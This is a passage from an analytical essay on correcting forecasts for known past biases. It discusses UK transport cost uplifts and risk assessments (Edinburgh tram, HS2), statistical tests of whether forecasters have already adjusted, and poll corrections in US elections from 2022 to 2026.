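The department has adopted most of the study's figures. Its 2024 guidance sets uplifts at the three stages of 46%, 23% and 20% for roads (the study's averages for British roads alone) and 56%, 33% and 30% for rail. The department tells planners to apply these uplifts to the base estimate. A planner who still starts from the QRA mean, as under the older guidance, would now add 20% at the full business case instead of 3%.

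The wording makes this mistake easier. Near the beginning, the Department for Transport states that a QRA does not remove the need to adjust for optimism bias. A planner who stopped reading there might well add both the QRA's allowance and the uplift to the same estimate. But in the same introduction the department calls the two methods "alternative approaches" for reporting a cost, and it explains how to choose between them in a later section. Planners should calculate two separate totals, the base estimate plus the QRA's allowance and the base estimate plus the uplift, and report one of them.

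The department expects the total with the uplift to be higher than the QRA total, because past overruns include surprises that no list of risks contains, and it expects planners to report the higher figure in most cases. If the QRA total is higher, the project may be riskier than the average of its class. A large gap in either direction may mean that the planners have misunderstood the risks. Planners also have to compare the same costs, because a QRA typically covers construction and operation, whereas the standard uplifts apply to construction only.

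Official guidance allows one exception to reporting a single adjustment. Project promoters who calculate their own uplift from strong evidence may add it either to the base estimate alone or to the base estimate and the QRA allowance combined. Adding it to the combined figure is sound if they measured the uplift from overruns above past QRA means. If they measured it from overruns above base estimates, adding it to the combined figure is double correction.

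Promoters may also use a lower uplift than the standard one if they can show that their risk assessment draws on a large database of similar schemes, allows for unlisted risks and has been independently checked. The department names Highways England's project control system as a case where this has worked. The department therefore accepts that *a* can be well above zero, but the promoter must prove it.

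The department's web page for *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* describes the May 2024 text as the previous version, so a planner should take her percentages from the current one. The department's *Forthcoming change* (2026) lists the revisions that follow from the new Green Book. It covers the data tables and the unit on cost-benefit analysis, but not the unit on scheme costs.

Under HM Treasury's Green Book, planners instead deal with the overlap by starting with the full uplift and reducing it as they prevent particular risks. The Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes a project with a base estimate of £100 million and an uplift of 66%. The planners identify a risk that would add £30 million, and spend £10 million to prevent it. They cut the uplift from £66 million to £36 million, so the total, including the £10 million, falls from £166 million to £146 million.

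The principle is right, but the subtraction can remove too much. An average of past overruns includes each risk at its average cost across all projects. If a risk occurs in half of projects and adds £30 million when it does, it contributes £15 million to the average, so preventing it justifies subtracting only £15 million. The Treasury's example gives no probability, and subtracting the full £30 million is correct only if the risk was certain to occur.

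The Green Book's definition of contingency can cause the opposite error, because it adds what is left of the uplift to "the value of any remaining risk that has not been prevented". Suppose the planners had found the £30 million risk, given it a 50% chance and done nothing about it. Read literally, the definition makes their contingency £81 million, which is the full uplift of £66 million plus £15 million for the risk. But if the 66% comes from past overruns, it already includes the cost of such risks. The Treasury's example avoids this problem because its planners have prevented every risk they found.

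### When planners say that risk is already included

A planner who wants to avoid an uplift can point to the QRA and argue that the estimate already includes risk. That may be true, and the layers show where to check, but they don't show whether the QRA is any good. Its probabilities are usually expert guesses. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that a simulation's output looks scientific but rests on subjective judgement, and the department accepts that every step of a QRA is open to bias.

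According to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, Edinburgh's tram line from the airport to Newhaven had an initial budget of £545 million and was due to open in 2011. It opened in 2014, only as far as York Place in the city centre. A public inquiry put the cost of this shortened line at £835.7 million, 53% more than the initial budget for the full line.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined the project's treatment of risk for the inquiry. A 2005 draft business case reported more than 95% confidence that the project would stay within its funding, although other data available to the planners implied a 20% chance of exceeding it. The QRA put the cost of risk at 15% at P90, meaning that the planners saw only a 10% chance that risks would add more. Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculate the actual overrun at 52% after inflation. They conclude that the QRA seems to have increased the optimism it was supposed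 to reduce, and that the project relied solely on its own planners' view of the risks.

One overrun proves little about a forecast, but the QRA was also out of line with other projects, which is stronger evidence. In the 2020 study, the median rail project overran its base estimate by 19% at the full business case. Edinburgh's planners thought they had a 90% chance of a smaller overrun than that. The study appeared long after their work, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider 15% low even by the official guidance of the time.

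These figures also give a rough upper limit on the absorbed share. The average rail overrun in the study was 30%. A QRA with a P90 of 15% will normally have a mean below 15%, so it would have removed less than half of the average bias. By the one-half rule, even adding the full 30% on top of the QRA would have been better than accepting the planners' claim that they had covered the risk. Replacing the QRA allowance with a 30% uplift on the base estimate would have been better still.

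The inquiry's chair, Lord Hardie, reported in 2023. According to The Herald's *Edinburgh tram inquiry reveals litany of avoidable failures*, he criticised tie, the council-owned company in charge of the project, for failing to follow the guidance on optimism bias, so that successive business cases underestimated the cost. The Independent reported that he called the business cases given to councillors in 2007 "misleading" about the allowance for risk. Flyvbjerg and Budzier were less critical, judging that tie had treated risk much as similar projects did at the time. They laid some of the blame on official guidance that mixed the two methods and did not make clear which figure an uplift applied to.

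A larger allowance would have given councillors a more realistic cost to vote on, but it would not have made the trams cheaper. Hardie found that the main cause of the failure was the construction contract, whose terms led to disputes and work stoppages. He recommended that the business case for any future light-rail project include a risk assessment that takes account of optimism bias (The Edinburgh Reporter, *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, 2023). The business case for the later extension to Newhaven included £50 million for optimism bias.

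Evidence from Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, points the other way. The 2015 *Optimism Bias Study*, by De Reyck and others, compared the company's estimates with final costs. At the two earliest stages of a project, the median overrun above the base estimate was 40% and 60%. At the next three stages, measured from the QRA mean, it was 0%, 0% and −1%. The typical project therefore cost about as much as its QRA mean, and adding an uplift would have made the estimate too high. The average overrun was probably higher than the median, as is usual with construction costs.

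It is doubtful how far this applies to large projects. Half of the Network Rail projects in the database cost less than about £650,000, and most were maintenance or improvements to existing lines. Planners who do similar small jobs every year get plenty of feedback on their estimates, but a city building its first modern tram line gets none until it is too late to revise them.

The researchers behind the 2015 study removed contingency from planners' estimates before measuring optimism bias. In a note on the study, the Department for Transport therefore warns that an optimism-bias level of 20% does not mean the planners' total was 20% too low, a misreading that leads to double correction. When the estimates included the uplifts and contingencies used at the time, final costs were on average only 7% higher. If planners had routinely corrected twice, final costs should have been lower than the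 estimates.

According to the same note, the planners of High Speed 2 (HS2), the new railway from London to Birmingham, used a large QRA instead of percentage uplifts. They based it on the final costs of other projects and a detailed list of risks. The department therefore said that its revised rail uplifts would not affect the business case for Phase 1. HS2's approach is better in principle than Edinburgh's because it includes evidence from completed projects. But a reader of the business case cannot tell from the method alone how much of the usual bias it removed. She would need to add the standard uplift to the same base estimate and compare the total with the QRA's, as the department now advises.

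In May 2026, after a reset of the HS2 programme, the Department for Transport compared finishing Phase 1 with cancelling it. According to its *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1 decision to continue delivery* (2026), officials applied an optimism-bias adjustment to the estimated cost of cancelling the railway and making the sites safe. This is reasonable, since nobody has much experience of cancelling a half-built high-speed line. But raising the cost of cancellation makes continuing look better, so anyone using the comparison should check that the cost of finishing contains an equivalent allowance. If it doesn't, the adjustment can bias the choice even if it is the right size.

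### Budgets that get spent

Final costs are the natural test of whether a budget was too large. If projects with both a QRA and an uplift regularly finish well below budget, their planners have probably corrected twice. But the test is imperfect, because the size of the budget can affect the final cost.

The department's guidance summarises a 2013 report by the Infrastructure Risk Group, based on six case studies that included Crossrail and Heathrow Airport. The group found that planners underestimated costs to get projects approved. It also found that managers asked for excessive contingencies, the money set aside for risks, at the start of projects where getting more funds was difficult. Managers had less reason to prevent risks if they had to return unused risk money before a project was complete.

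Suppose the invented road scheme would cost £122 million under a tight budget, but its managers have £144 million. They accept more design changes and argue less with contractors, and the road costs £140 million. The forecast will then look only £4 million too high, although the double correction added £22 million. A later analyst will find that adding the uplift to the QRA mean gives accurate forecasts, and will recommend it. The hospital manager in the earlier examples doesn't face this problem, because hiring more staff for January doesn't make more people ill.

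An average close to budget is therefore weak evidence that the budget was a good forecast. Network Rail's 7% average overrun is more informative, because the estimates already included allowances. Spending to the limit can explain why a project uses its whole allowance, but does not easily explain an overrun beyond it.

The Treasury's remedy is to keep most of the contingency away from the project. The Green Book says departments should normally not give it to the project's managers, but should use the figure to plan their own reserves. This saves money and makes the records more useful, because final costs then depend less on how generous the forecast was.

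### Questions to ask a forecast's maker

A poll or an expert's forecast rarely comes with a list of the adjustments already made to it, so the user has to ask. The following questions apply to any forecast that someone proposes to correct.

1. What was the number before you made any allowance for risk or for past errors? If there is no such number, what would your usual method have given?
2. What did you add or subtract afterwards, by how much, and on what evidence?
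3. Is the result a most likely value, a median, a mean or a deliberately safe figure such as P80?
4. Did past errors enter anywhere else, for example through higher assumed prices or a changed model?
5. From which version of past forecasts did the proposed correction's author measure the errors: the raw figures, or the figures after their makers' own adjustments? The user should apply the correction to the same version of the new forecast.
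6. Do the old errors and the new forecast cover the same thing, at the same stage, with the same treatment of inflation?
7. If you say that the forecast already allows for the old bias, how does it compare with the raw figure plus the average past error?
8. Can the forecast affect the outcome, as a budget can affect spending?

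## Testing whether forecasters have changed their forecasts

Experts who forecast by judgement may not know how much a past error has changed their forecasts, so their answers to questions about this can be incomplete. The user then has to infer the adjustment already in the forecasts, and seven tests can help. Four give results as soon as the new forecasts appear, but the other three have to wait for outcomes, which can take years.

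Most of the tests compare forecasts from before and after the publicity date, so the user should choose that date before she looks at the numbers. Otherwise she may pick whichever date gives the clearest result. Sometimes there is more than one plausible date. Steinhardt reported the large underestimate on MATH in July 2022. In a September 2025 paper, cited in its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) had underestimated AI progress on MATH and two other benchmarks. A panel member may have heard of the misses on either occasion, or on neither.

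### Before the outcomes arrive

The quickest test is to read the forecasters' written explanations, if they gave any. The user counts how many explanations mention past misses, comparing those written before and after the publicity date, and notes any figures. A panel member who writes "I got 62%, but we were too low last year, so I'm saying 70%" has disclosed an 8-point adjustment. Most explanations are vaguer. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen people who had forecast scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The median forecast was 20 points too low, mainly, it seemed, because people had not extrapolated the existing trend and because they expected AI companies to hold back high scores to avoid scrutiny. Neither reason suggests that forecasters had allowed for earlier underestimates, but people who explain their forecasts may not be typical of those who don't.

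Forecasters' accounts of themselves can also mislead. German economists failed to foresee the depth of the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. For *Never Change a Losing Horse?*, Döpke, Fritsche and Waldhof later asked 266 forecasters whether their institutions had changed as a result, and about a third replied. The vast majority denied that they now tried harder to avoid forecasting too high or too low. The most common answer was that they used new methods, but the forecasters generally left these out when they listed the methods they used.

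Döpke, Fritsche and Müller (2018), in *Has Macroeconomic Forecasting changed after the Great Recession?*, examined 17 series of growth and inflation forecasts from 14 institutions. Accuracy had barely changed, but the errors after the crisis suggested that forecasters had a stronger incentive to avoid overestimating growth. Forecasters may have become more cautious without noticing, or a changed economy may have produced the pattern. When forecasters say they have made an adjustment, that is decent evidence that they have, but silence or denial is poor evidence that they haven't.

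If the explanations don't show whether the forecasters have adjusted, the user can compare the forecasts with a *trend baseline*, a mechanical extrapolation that uses only the data available on the forecast date. Suppose a panel forecasts how many patients a month each of 20 new video clinics will treat in a year's time. The clinics now average 1,000 patients a month, and extending their past figures in straight lines gives an average of 1,200. The panel's forecasts average 1,120, so the panel expects a gain of 120, which is 60% of the trend baseline's gain of 200.

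A year later, the average clinic treats 1,200 patients, and a published review shows that the panel's forecast was 80 too low. Extending the trend now gives 1,400. The panel forecasts 1,410, a gain of 210, which is 105% of the trend's gain of 200. If it had kept to 60% of the trend's gain, it would have forecast 1,320. Its actual forecast is 90 higher, and 80 would have been enough to remove the old bias if growth stays on trend. The absorbed share is 90/80, or about 1.1, so the user should not raise the forecast any further.

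This result depends on how well the trend has predicted growth in the past. If clinics like these usually grow by 120% of what the trend predicts, the panel's old shortfall was 60% of the trend's predicted gain instead of 40%. The panel has made up 45 percentage points of that shortfall, so the absorbed share is only 45/60, or 0.75.

The result also depends on the choice of trend, because a curve that bends upwards predicts a larger gain than a straight line, and one that flattens predicts a smaller gain. The user should choose a method before she sees the forecasts, apply it on both dates, and check that a reasonable alternative gives a similar shift. If the trend predicts almost no gain, the percentages become meaningless and she should compare the gap in the number of patients instead.

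*Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2011) uses a statistical program's forecasts as the baseline for measuring how managers changed theirs. At a large pharmaceutical company, the program forecast each product's monthly sales, and 21 managers, each in a different country, then adjusted its figures. In August and September 2007, the company showed the managers how they had been adjusting the forecasts and how accurate the results were, and explained how the program worked. The managers' forecasts averaged 15.4% above the program's before this feedback and 7.0% above in the next three months, so they had given up about half of their upward adjustment. Their accuracy relative to the program also seemed to improve, but chance alone would produce an improvement that large about 7% of the time.

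The averages may exaggerate how much a typical manager changed. The share of forecasts above the program's fell only from 57% to 54%. The share that were at least double the program's fell from 2.6% to 1.6%, and a few forecasts that large can change an average substantially. Seven of the 21 managers did not reduce their average adjustment. Legerstee and Franses had no control group, and they compared about a year of forecasts with a single autumn, so the season may explain part of the difference.

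A user with access to the panel can ask each forecaster for her actual forecast and for what she would have forecast without any allowance for past misses. The difference is her own estimate of the adjustment already in her forecast. This works best with forecasters whose method produces a number before they apply judgement. The ECB (2024), the euro area's central bank, surveyed 41 institutions about how they forecast the economy and found that most of their forecasts were a model's output adjusted by judgement.

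But the model's output may also include the adjustment. About two-thirds of the institutions regularly checked their accuracy. The most common single response to the results was to adjust their judgement, but changes to the models were more common when combined. A forecaster who has re-estimated her model since the miss would have to run the old model again to recover the old number, not just leave out her judgement.

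Asking the question may also prompt forecasters to invent an allowance they never made. Their answers can be checked against the trend baseline. The video clinic panel's number without the allowance should be close to 1,320, which includes 60% of the trend's gain. If the panel instead reports 1,390 without the allowance and 1,410 with it, the stated allowance explains only 20 of the 90 patients added to the forecast. The rest could be a response to news or an adjustment that the forecasters don't recognise as one.

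An experiment gives firmer evidence. The user randomly splits the panel in half, shows a table of the panel's past forecasts and outcomes to one half, and then asks everyone to forecast the same new outcomes. Both halves have followed the same news, so only the table or chance can explain a difference between their average forecasts. If the half that saw the table gives higher forecasts, the other half had probably not made full use of the record.

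If the halves agree, either everyone had already allowed for the past misses or nobody considers them relevant. Comparing both halves with the trend baseline helps distinguish these explanations, because forecasts at 105% of the trend's gain fit the first and forecasts at 60% fit the second. The table may also make forecasters overcorrect, as blunt instructions to correct for bias did with some students in Petty and colleagues' experiments. The experiment fails if panel members show each other the table.

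The table should state the average miss, because a list of outcomes may teach forecasters little. Legerstee and Franses, reviewing earlier experiments, report that outcomes alone are typically the least effective feedback, because forecasters struggle to separate systematic error from noise. Summaries have a mixed record. Remus, O'Connor and Griggs found in 1996 that accuracy statistics helped no more than outcomes did. In Benson and Önkal's *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback on their calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched how often the events happened) improved it and made them less prone to forecast too high.

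### After the outcomes arrive

Once outcomes are available, the user can compare the average signed error of forecasts made before and after the bias was publicized. If it has fallen from +10 points to +2, the forecasters appear to have removed 8 of the 10 points, an absorbed share of 0.8. Both sets of forecasts should cover the same kind of question over the same time horizon. The earlier set should include every forecast, because the errors reported in the news tend to exaggerate the bias.

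Errors can also change because forecasters start reporting a different statistic. In the ECB's surveys, the share of institutions that gave the mean as their forecast fell from 75% in 2008 to 46% in 2023, while more gave the median or the most likely value. For a quantity with a skewed distribution, such as a construction cost, that change would alter the average error even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

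If the forecasters gave probabilities for a range of outcomes, the user can check where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution. An outcome at the 90th percentile is one that the forecaster thought had a 10% chance of being exceeded. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. If the outcomes bunch in the upper half, the forecasts were too low. If that bunching disappears after the publicity date, the forecasters may have adjusted. When the medians are unbiased, 15 or more of 20 independent outcomes will fall on the same side of the median only about 4% of the time.

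This test can show whether forecasters who learned of a large error kept the same middle estimate and widened the range around it, a response that average errors can miss. In Bolger and Önkal-Atay's *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), people's ranges were too narrow at first but improved significantly after feedback. Outcomes clustered at both ends of the distribution suggest that the ranges are too narrow, while outcomes clustered in the middle suggest that they are too wide. If forecasters have only widened their ranges, the user still needs to correct the middle estimate.

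Percentiles also let analysts combine questions with different units, but combining them can hide biases that run in opposite directions, leaving both uncorrected. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied the test to 69 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. He reversed the scale wherever a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant progress was faster than forecast. The combined outcomes were spread evenly enough to show no sign of bias. But when he separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

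If a review publicised the bias in some quantities but not in others, the user can compare how the errors changed in each group. Suppose the average error falls from +10 to +2 for the publicised quantities, and from +9 to +6 for the rest. Something other than publicity probably caused about 3 points of the fall in both groups, which leaves 5 of the 8 points in the publicised group as the effect of publicity.

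The comparison assumes that forecasts in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This is easier to believe if their biases were similar initially, so benchmarks and paper counts would make a poor pair. The comparison also assumes that the review did not lead forecasters to change their forecasts of quantities it left out. A panel that has read about its underestimates for one hospital may well raise its forecasts for a neighboring one too, and the test will then understate the effect.

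### How many forecasts the user needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the individual errors, and d the shift in average error that the user wants to detect. With n independent forecasts in each period, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Suppose she accepts a 5% chance of reporting a shift when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The shift then has to equal 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors, which gives

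n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/d)².

To detect a shift of 10 points when the standard deviation is 12, she needs 23 forecasts from before the publicity date and 23 from after it. To detect a shift of 5 points, she needs 91 from each period.

New forecasts can't easily make up for a shortage of old ones. If she has only 15 forecasts from before the publicity date, she needs 46 from after it to detect the 10-point shift. If she has 11 or fewer old forecasts, no number of new ones is enough, because the old average is too uncertain.

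The test comparing publicised and unpublicised quantities uses four averages instead of two, so it needs about twice as many forecasts in each group, or 46 to detect the 10-point shift. The formula also works for the experiment on half a panel, with σ as the spread between members' forecasts. If that spread is 12 points, 23 people in each half are enough to detect a 10-point difference.

In that experiment, each person counts as a separate observation as long as members answer independently. When the user measures errors instead, a hundred experts who forecast the same outcome don't count as a hundred observations, because any surprise affects all their errors. Errors on different questions that resolve in the same year are also related, though less strongly. If a panel forecasts bed occupancy at 20 hospitals and a flu epidemic arrives, all 20 errors move in the same direction.

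If ρ is the correlation between errors in the same year, m forecasts from that year are equivalent to only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 20 hospitals provide the equivalent of 20/6.7, or about 3, independent forecasts a year. Adding more hospitals barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3. At 3 a year, she would need eight years of forecasts on each side of the publicity date to reach 23.

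Few users will have that much data, so they should be careful with a result that shows no significant change. With five independent forecasts in each period and the same standard deviation of 12, the test would detect the complete removal of a 10-point bias only about a quarter of the time. Reporting a range is more useful. If the average error fell by 8 points in this sample, the 95% interval for the true change would run from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 7, so the forecasters may have overcorrected badly or not adjusted at all.

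### Other reasons for a change

Forecasts also change in response to ordinary news, and the event that exposes a bias is often news itself. The surge in euro-area inflation that began in 2021 showed forecasters that their forecasts had been too low, but it also gave them good reason to expect higher inflation. About 60% of the institutions in the ECB's survey said the surge had led them to change their models or long-term forecasts, and many commented that they had raised their expectations. Those answers don't show how much of the increase was meant to correct for past misses.

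A trend baseline reflects an announcement only once its effects appear in the data. If the health service promises to pay for all video appointments, a sensible panel will raise its forecasts at once, but the trend won't rise until more patients arrive. The user would then mistake a reaction to the promise for an embedded adjustment. The random experiment avoids this problem because both halves know about the promise. Comparing publicised with unpublicised quantities avoids it only if the news affects both groups equally.

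A panel's average forecast can change because its membership changes. Suppose five members forecast 60% and five forecast 70%, so the average is 65%. If five people who forecast 70% replace the five low forecasters, the average rises to 70% although nobody has changed their forecast. Engelberg, Manski and Williams, in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, document such changes in membership in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and recommend following individual forecasters instead of the average.

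Turnover can be high. About half of the German forecasters whom Döpke and colleagues surveyed had not been in the profession in the years before the 2008 crisis. The user should compare only people who forecast on both dates, though those who missed by the most may have left. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that following the same people may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise in AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a standing panel that makes this possible and has answered one question twice, about a year apart.

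When change in the world speeds up or slows down, forecasters' errors will change even if the same people keep forecasting in the same way. The table shows what could happen to the video clinic panel after the review of its record. The trend predicts a gain of 200 patients in every row.

| Case | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 120 | 200 | +80 |
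| Panel adjusts, growth stays on trend | 210 | 200 | −10 |
| Panel does not adjust, growth slows | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Panel adjusts, growth speeds up | 210 | 290 | +80 |

The panel had not adjusted for its bias when growth slowed, but it had when growth sped up. The forecasts' share of the trend's gain shows this, at 60% in the first case and 105% in the second. The errors alone would suggest the opposite. This matters for the next correction, because a bias that disappeared only because growth slowed will return if growth recovers.

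Forecasters' average error can shift several times without a review prompting the shifts. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor describes a study with Frydman of US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021. They used a statistical procedure to search the whole period for breaks in the average error and found several. They attribute these breaks to changes in how inflation behaved and to forecasters' attempts to anticipate and respond to those changes.

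They also looked at a well-known pattern in the errors: when forecasters raise their inflation forecasts, inflation tends to turn out higher still. The pattern is clear in the full record, but in tests that allowed for breaks, it was statistically significant only from 1972 to early 1974. A user who corrected later forecasts for it would have been removing a bias that no longer existed.

If the record is long enough, a user can compare the change in average error before and after the publicity date with the changes at many other dates. If the average error often shifts by 8 points in years without publicity, an 8-point shift after a critical review is weak evidence that the forecasters reacted to it.

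## Corrected polls in American and British elections

Corrections to election polls are tested faster than corrections to most other forecasts. When polls miss in one direction, the news covers it for weeks. Pollsters change their methods before the next election, and some people who use the polls add their own correction. A poll measures opinion at the time of the interviews, but most readers treat the last polls before an election as a forecast.

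The figures below are for leads, meaning one party's percentage minus the other's. Signed errors refer to the Republican lead, so a positive error means the polls underestimated the Republicans.

### RealClearPolitics in 2022

American polls underestimated Donald Trump's support in 2016 and did so by more in 2020. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, investigated both misses. According to its *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022), the first inquiry led to very specific recommendations on method. Pollsters therefore knew about the problem well before the congressional midterms of November 2022.

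RealClearPolitics, a website that averages polls, added a correction anyway. For each close Senate race, it worked out how far recent polls in that state had underestimated one of the parties, and shifted its current average by that amount. *Intriguing “Real Clear” Projections Show the GOP Winning the Senate* (Ellis, 2022) reported the figures twelve days before the vote. In Pennsylvania, the Democrat John Fetterman led Mehmet Oz by 1.3 points. The correction moved the average 3.9 points towards the Republicans, which put Oz ahead by 2.6, but Fetterman won by 4.9.

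| State | Raw average | Correction | Corrected average | Certified result | Error, raw | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Dem. +1.3 | 3.9 to Rep. | Rep. +2.6 | Dem. +4.9 | −3.6 | −7.5 |
| Arizona | Dem. +2.5 | 1.6 to Rep. | Dem. +0.9 | Dem. +4.9 | −2.4 | −4.0 |
| New Hampshire | Dem. +3.6 | 5.4 to Rep. | Rep. +1.8 | Dem. +9.1 | −5.5 | −10.9 |
| Nevada | Rep. +0.8 | 1.0 to Dem. | Dem. +0.2 | Dem. +0.8 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
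| Georgia | Dem. +0.3 | 1.4 to Rep. | Rep. +1.1 | Dem. +1.0 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| Average | | 2.3 to Rep. | | | −2.8 | −5.0 |

(The site's own table had the Republican ahead by 0.2 in Nevada, which Ellis takes to be a slip. The Georgia result is for the November vote, which led to a runoff.)

The correction nearly doubled the average error. It reduced the error only in Nevada, where it favoured the Democrat. But the raw averages were already 2.8 points too favourable to the Republicans, so more than half of the error in the corrected averages existed before the correction.

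The two largest corrections were in New Hampshire and Pennsylvania, the two states where the raw polls underestimated the Democrats most. This pattern would be expected if pollsters had adjusted most where they had previously missed most, but it could also easily arise by chance in only five races.

RealClearPolitics projected a Senate of 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats. The Democrats ended up with 51 seats, counting the independents who sat with them, after winning the Georgia runoff in December. The site called four states wrongly, and the correction accounts for two of them, Pennsylvania and Georgia. In Arizona and Nevada, the eventual winner led narrowly in the corrected averages, but the site called both states for the Republican. In New Hampshire it ignored its correction and rightly called the race for the Democrat, Maggie Hassan. If the site had called these five races for the leader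 in the raw averages, it would have projected a 50–50 Senate. Following the corrected averages, it would have projected 52 Republican seats.

So the site's editors seem to have added a further allowance to the published correction. Mediaite's *RealClearPolitics Projects Herschel Walker Loses, but GOP Takes Two Seats* reports that earlier that October they had already projected wins for Oz in Pennsylvania, where he trailed by 4.3 points, and for Blake Masters in Arizona, where he trailed by 4.1 and led in none of the seven polls. Corrections of 3.9 and 1.6 points would not have closed either gap.

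The raw averages then became less accurate. Joseph Campbell, who has written a history of polling failures, notes that the site's averages missed the final margins in Arizona and Pennsylvania by more than 4 points. The Democrats won both states by 4.9 points, so neither Democrat can have led by as much as a point in those averages. Critics blamed Republican-leaning pollsters such as Trafalgar, whose last New Hampshire poll showed Hassan narrowly behind. The site's senior elections analyst rejected that explanation. If the critics were right, the mix of polls had already roughly adjusted the averages toward the Republicans before anyone added the official correction.

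Forecasters who used other methods also leaned Republican, but less strongly. Campbell reports that FiveThirtyEight's main model gave Republicans a 59% chance of taking the Senate. The University of Virginia's Center for Politics (2022) gave them a small edge. Morris (2022) recalls in *The (good) pollsters got the midterms right* that The Economist's model showed the Senate as a toss-up.

Another correction that year shows how a user can misjudge the result. Polistat's *Polls Are Wrong* (2022) adjusted a model called ORACLE using average polling errors from 2018 and 2020. The adjustment lowered the most likely number of Democratic seats from 52 to 51, the number they won. But it did no better on the close states, because it fixed a wrong call in Nevada, created one in Pennsylvania, and left Georgia wrong.

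### Why the same correction would have worked in 2024

In 2024, polls underestimated Trump for the third time. AAPOR's post-mortem, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), analysed 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign and found that, across all offices, they overstated the Democrats' lead by 2.7 points. It also gives comparable figures for earlier elections.

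| Election | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed error, Republican lead | +3.1 | +0.1 | +4.6 | −0.6 | +2.7 |

The 2024 polls were 2.7 points too low on the Republicans. Correcting them by the average error of the previous two presidential elections, about 3.9 points, would have made them 1.2 points too high. Correcting by the average error of the four elections from 2016 to 2022 would have added 1.8 points and left them 0.9 too low. Correcting by the 2022 error alone would have moved them 0.6 points in the wrong direction.

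If the bias would otherwise have stayed at its 2020 level, pollsters had removed about 40% of it. Anchorage Daily News' *How did 2024 election polls fare* (2024) cites FiveThirtyEight figures for state presidential polls, in which the underestimate of Trump fell from 4.2 points to 2.7. That implies they removed 36%. Both shares are below half, so by the one-half rule a full correction was better than none.

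People drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump's support again* (2024) criticized pollsters for failing to fix the problem in four years. Pasek and colleagues called 2024 a good year, because the average miss, ignoring direction, had fallen from 5.3 points to 3.3, and state polls were the most accurate for any presidential election since 1944. Both views are fair, because the misses had become smaller but still mostly ran in the same direction.

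It is less clear that new methods were responsible. Pasek and colleagues found that most choices of method had little to do with a poll's accuracy. Polls did slightly better if they weighted by party identification, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample has the right mix of Republicans and Democrats. Republican-affiliated pollsters also did slightly better. The task force suspects that these pollsters publish numbers favorable to Republicans in most elections, which helps only when other polls lean Democratic.

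### The 2026 midterms

By autumn 2026 many people expected the polls to underestimate Republicans again. In an article quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026), Marc Novicoff described Democratic voters who saw good numbers and braced for disappointment.

In The Patriot Post's *Why I Don’t Think Republicans Are Going to Lose the Senate* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson cut the Democrats' national lead from about 8 points to about 6 to allow for polling bias. He based his case on how far Republicans had outperformed their September polls in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2024, but did not include 2022. He thought the expected shift was enough to save Republican senators or candidates in Maine, Iowa, Alaska, Kansas and South Carolina, among other states.

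The Democrats won all five of those races and took the Senate by 56 seats to 44. Their lead in the national House vote was on track to reach about 14 points when Morris (2026) reviewed the results in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. Erickson's correction had increased the error from 6 points to 8.

September errors were a poor basis for correcting later polls. Talking Points Memo's *Josh Goes Back to the Big Senate Data Dive* summarises research by the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini, who found that Senate polls had consistently overestimated Democrats in the summer. In presidential years part of that bias lasted until election day, but in midterms it practically disappeared on its own. A user who applied the September figure to final midterm polls would have corrected for a bias that was usually no longer there.

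Others showed a range of corrections instead of one. Orton (2026), in *Democratic Victory or Polling Miss*, worked out the Senate result if the polls were exactly right or missed by 2 or 4 points. Both misses favoured the Republicans, so the actual outcome lay outside his range. Morris and Marriner (2026), in *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats*, offered a better tool. It let readers apply each state's past errors from either the 2018 and 2022 midterms or the three elections with Trump on the ballot, which made it obvious that the correction depended on the choice of years.

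The polls themselves underestimated Democrats by an average of 3.5 points, according to Morris, who compared final polling averages with results in individual races and the national House vote. That is the fourth-largest miss in his data, which go back to 1998. Kellner (2026), in *Where America’s pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, calls it the largest this century, but he considers only the national vote, where the polls were off by about 5 points. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, reports that the RealClearPolitics averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the races for governor of Texas and senator from South Carolina, both of which Democrats won.

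### Did pollsters overcorrect?

Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, asks whether pollsters' efforts to fix their earlier misses caused the new miss. The main suspected cause is weighting by past vote, which pollsters widely adopted to ensure their samples included enough Trump voters. According to a Pew analysis he cites, nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by past vote or party.

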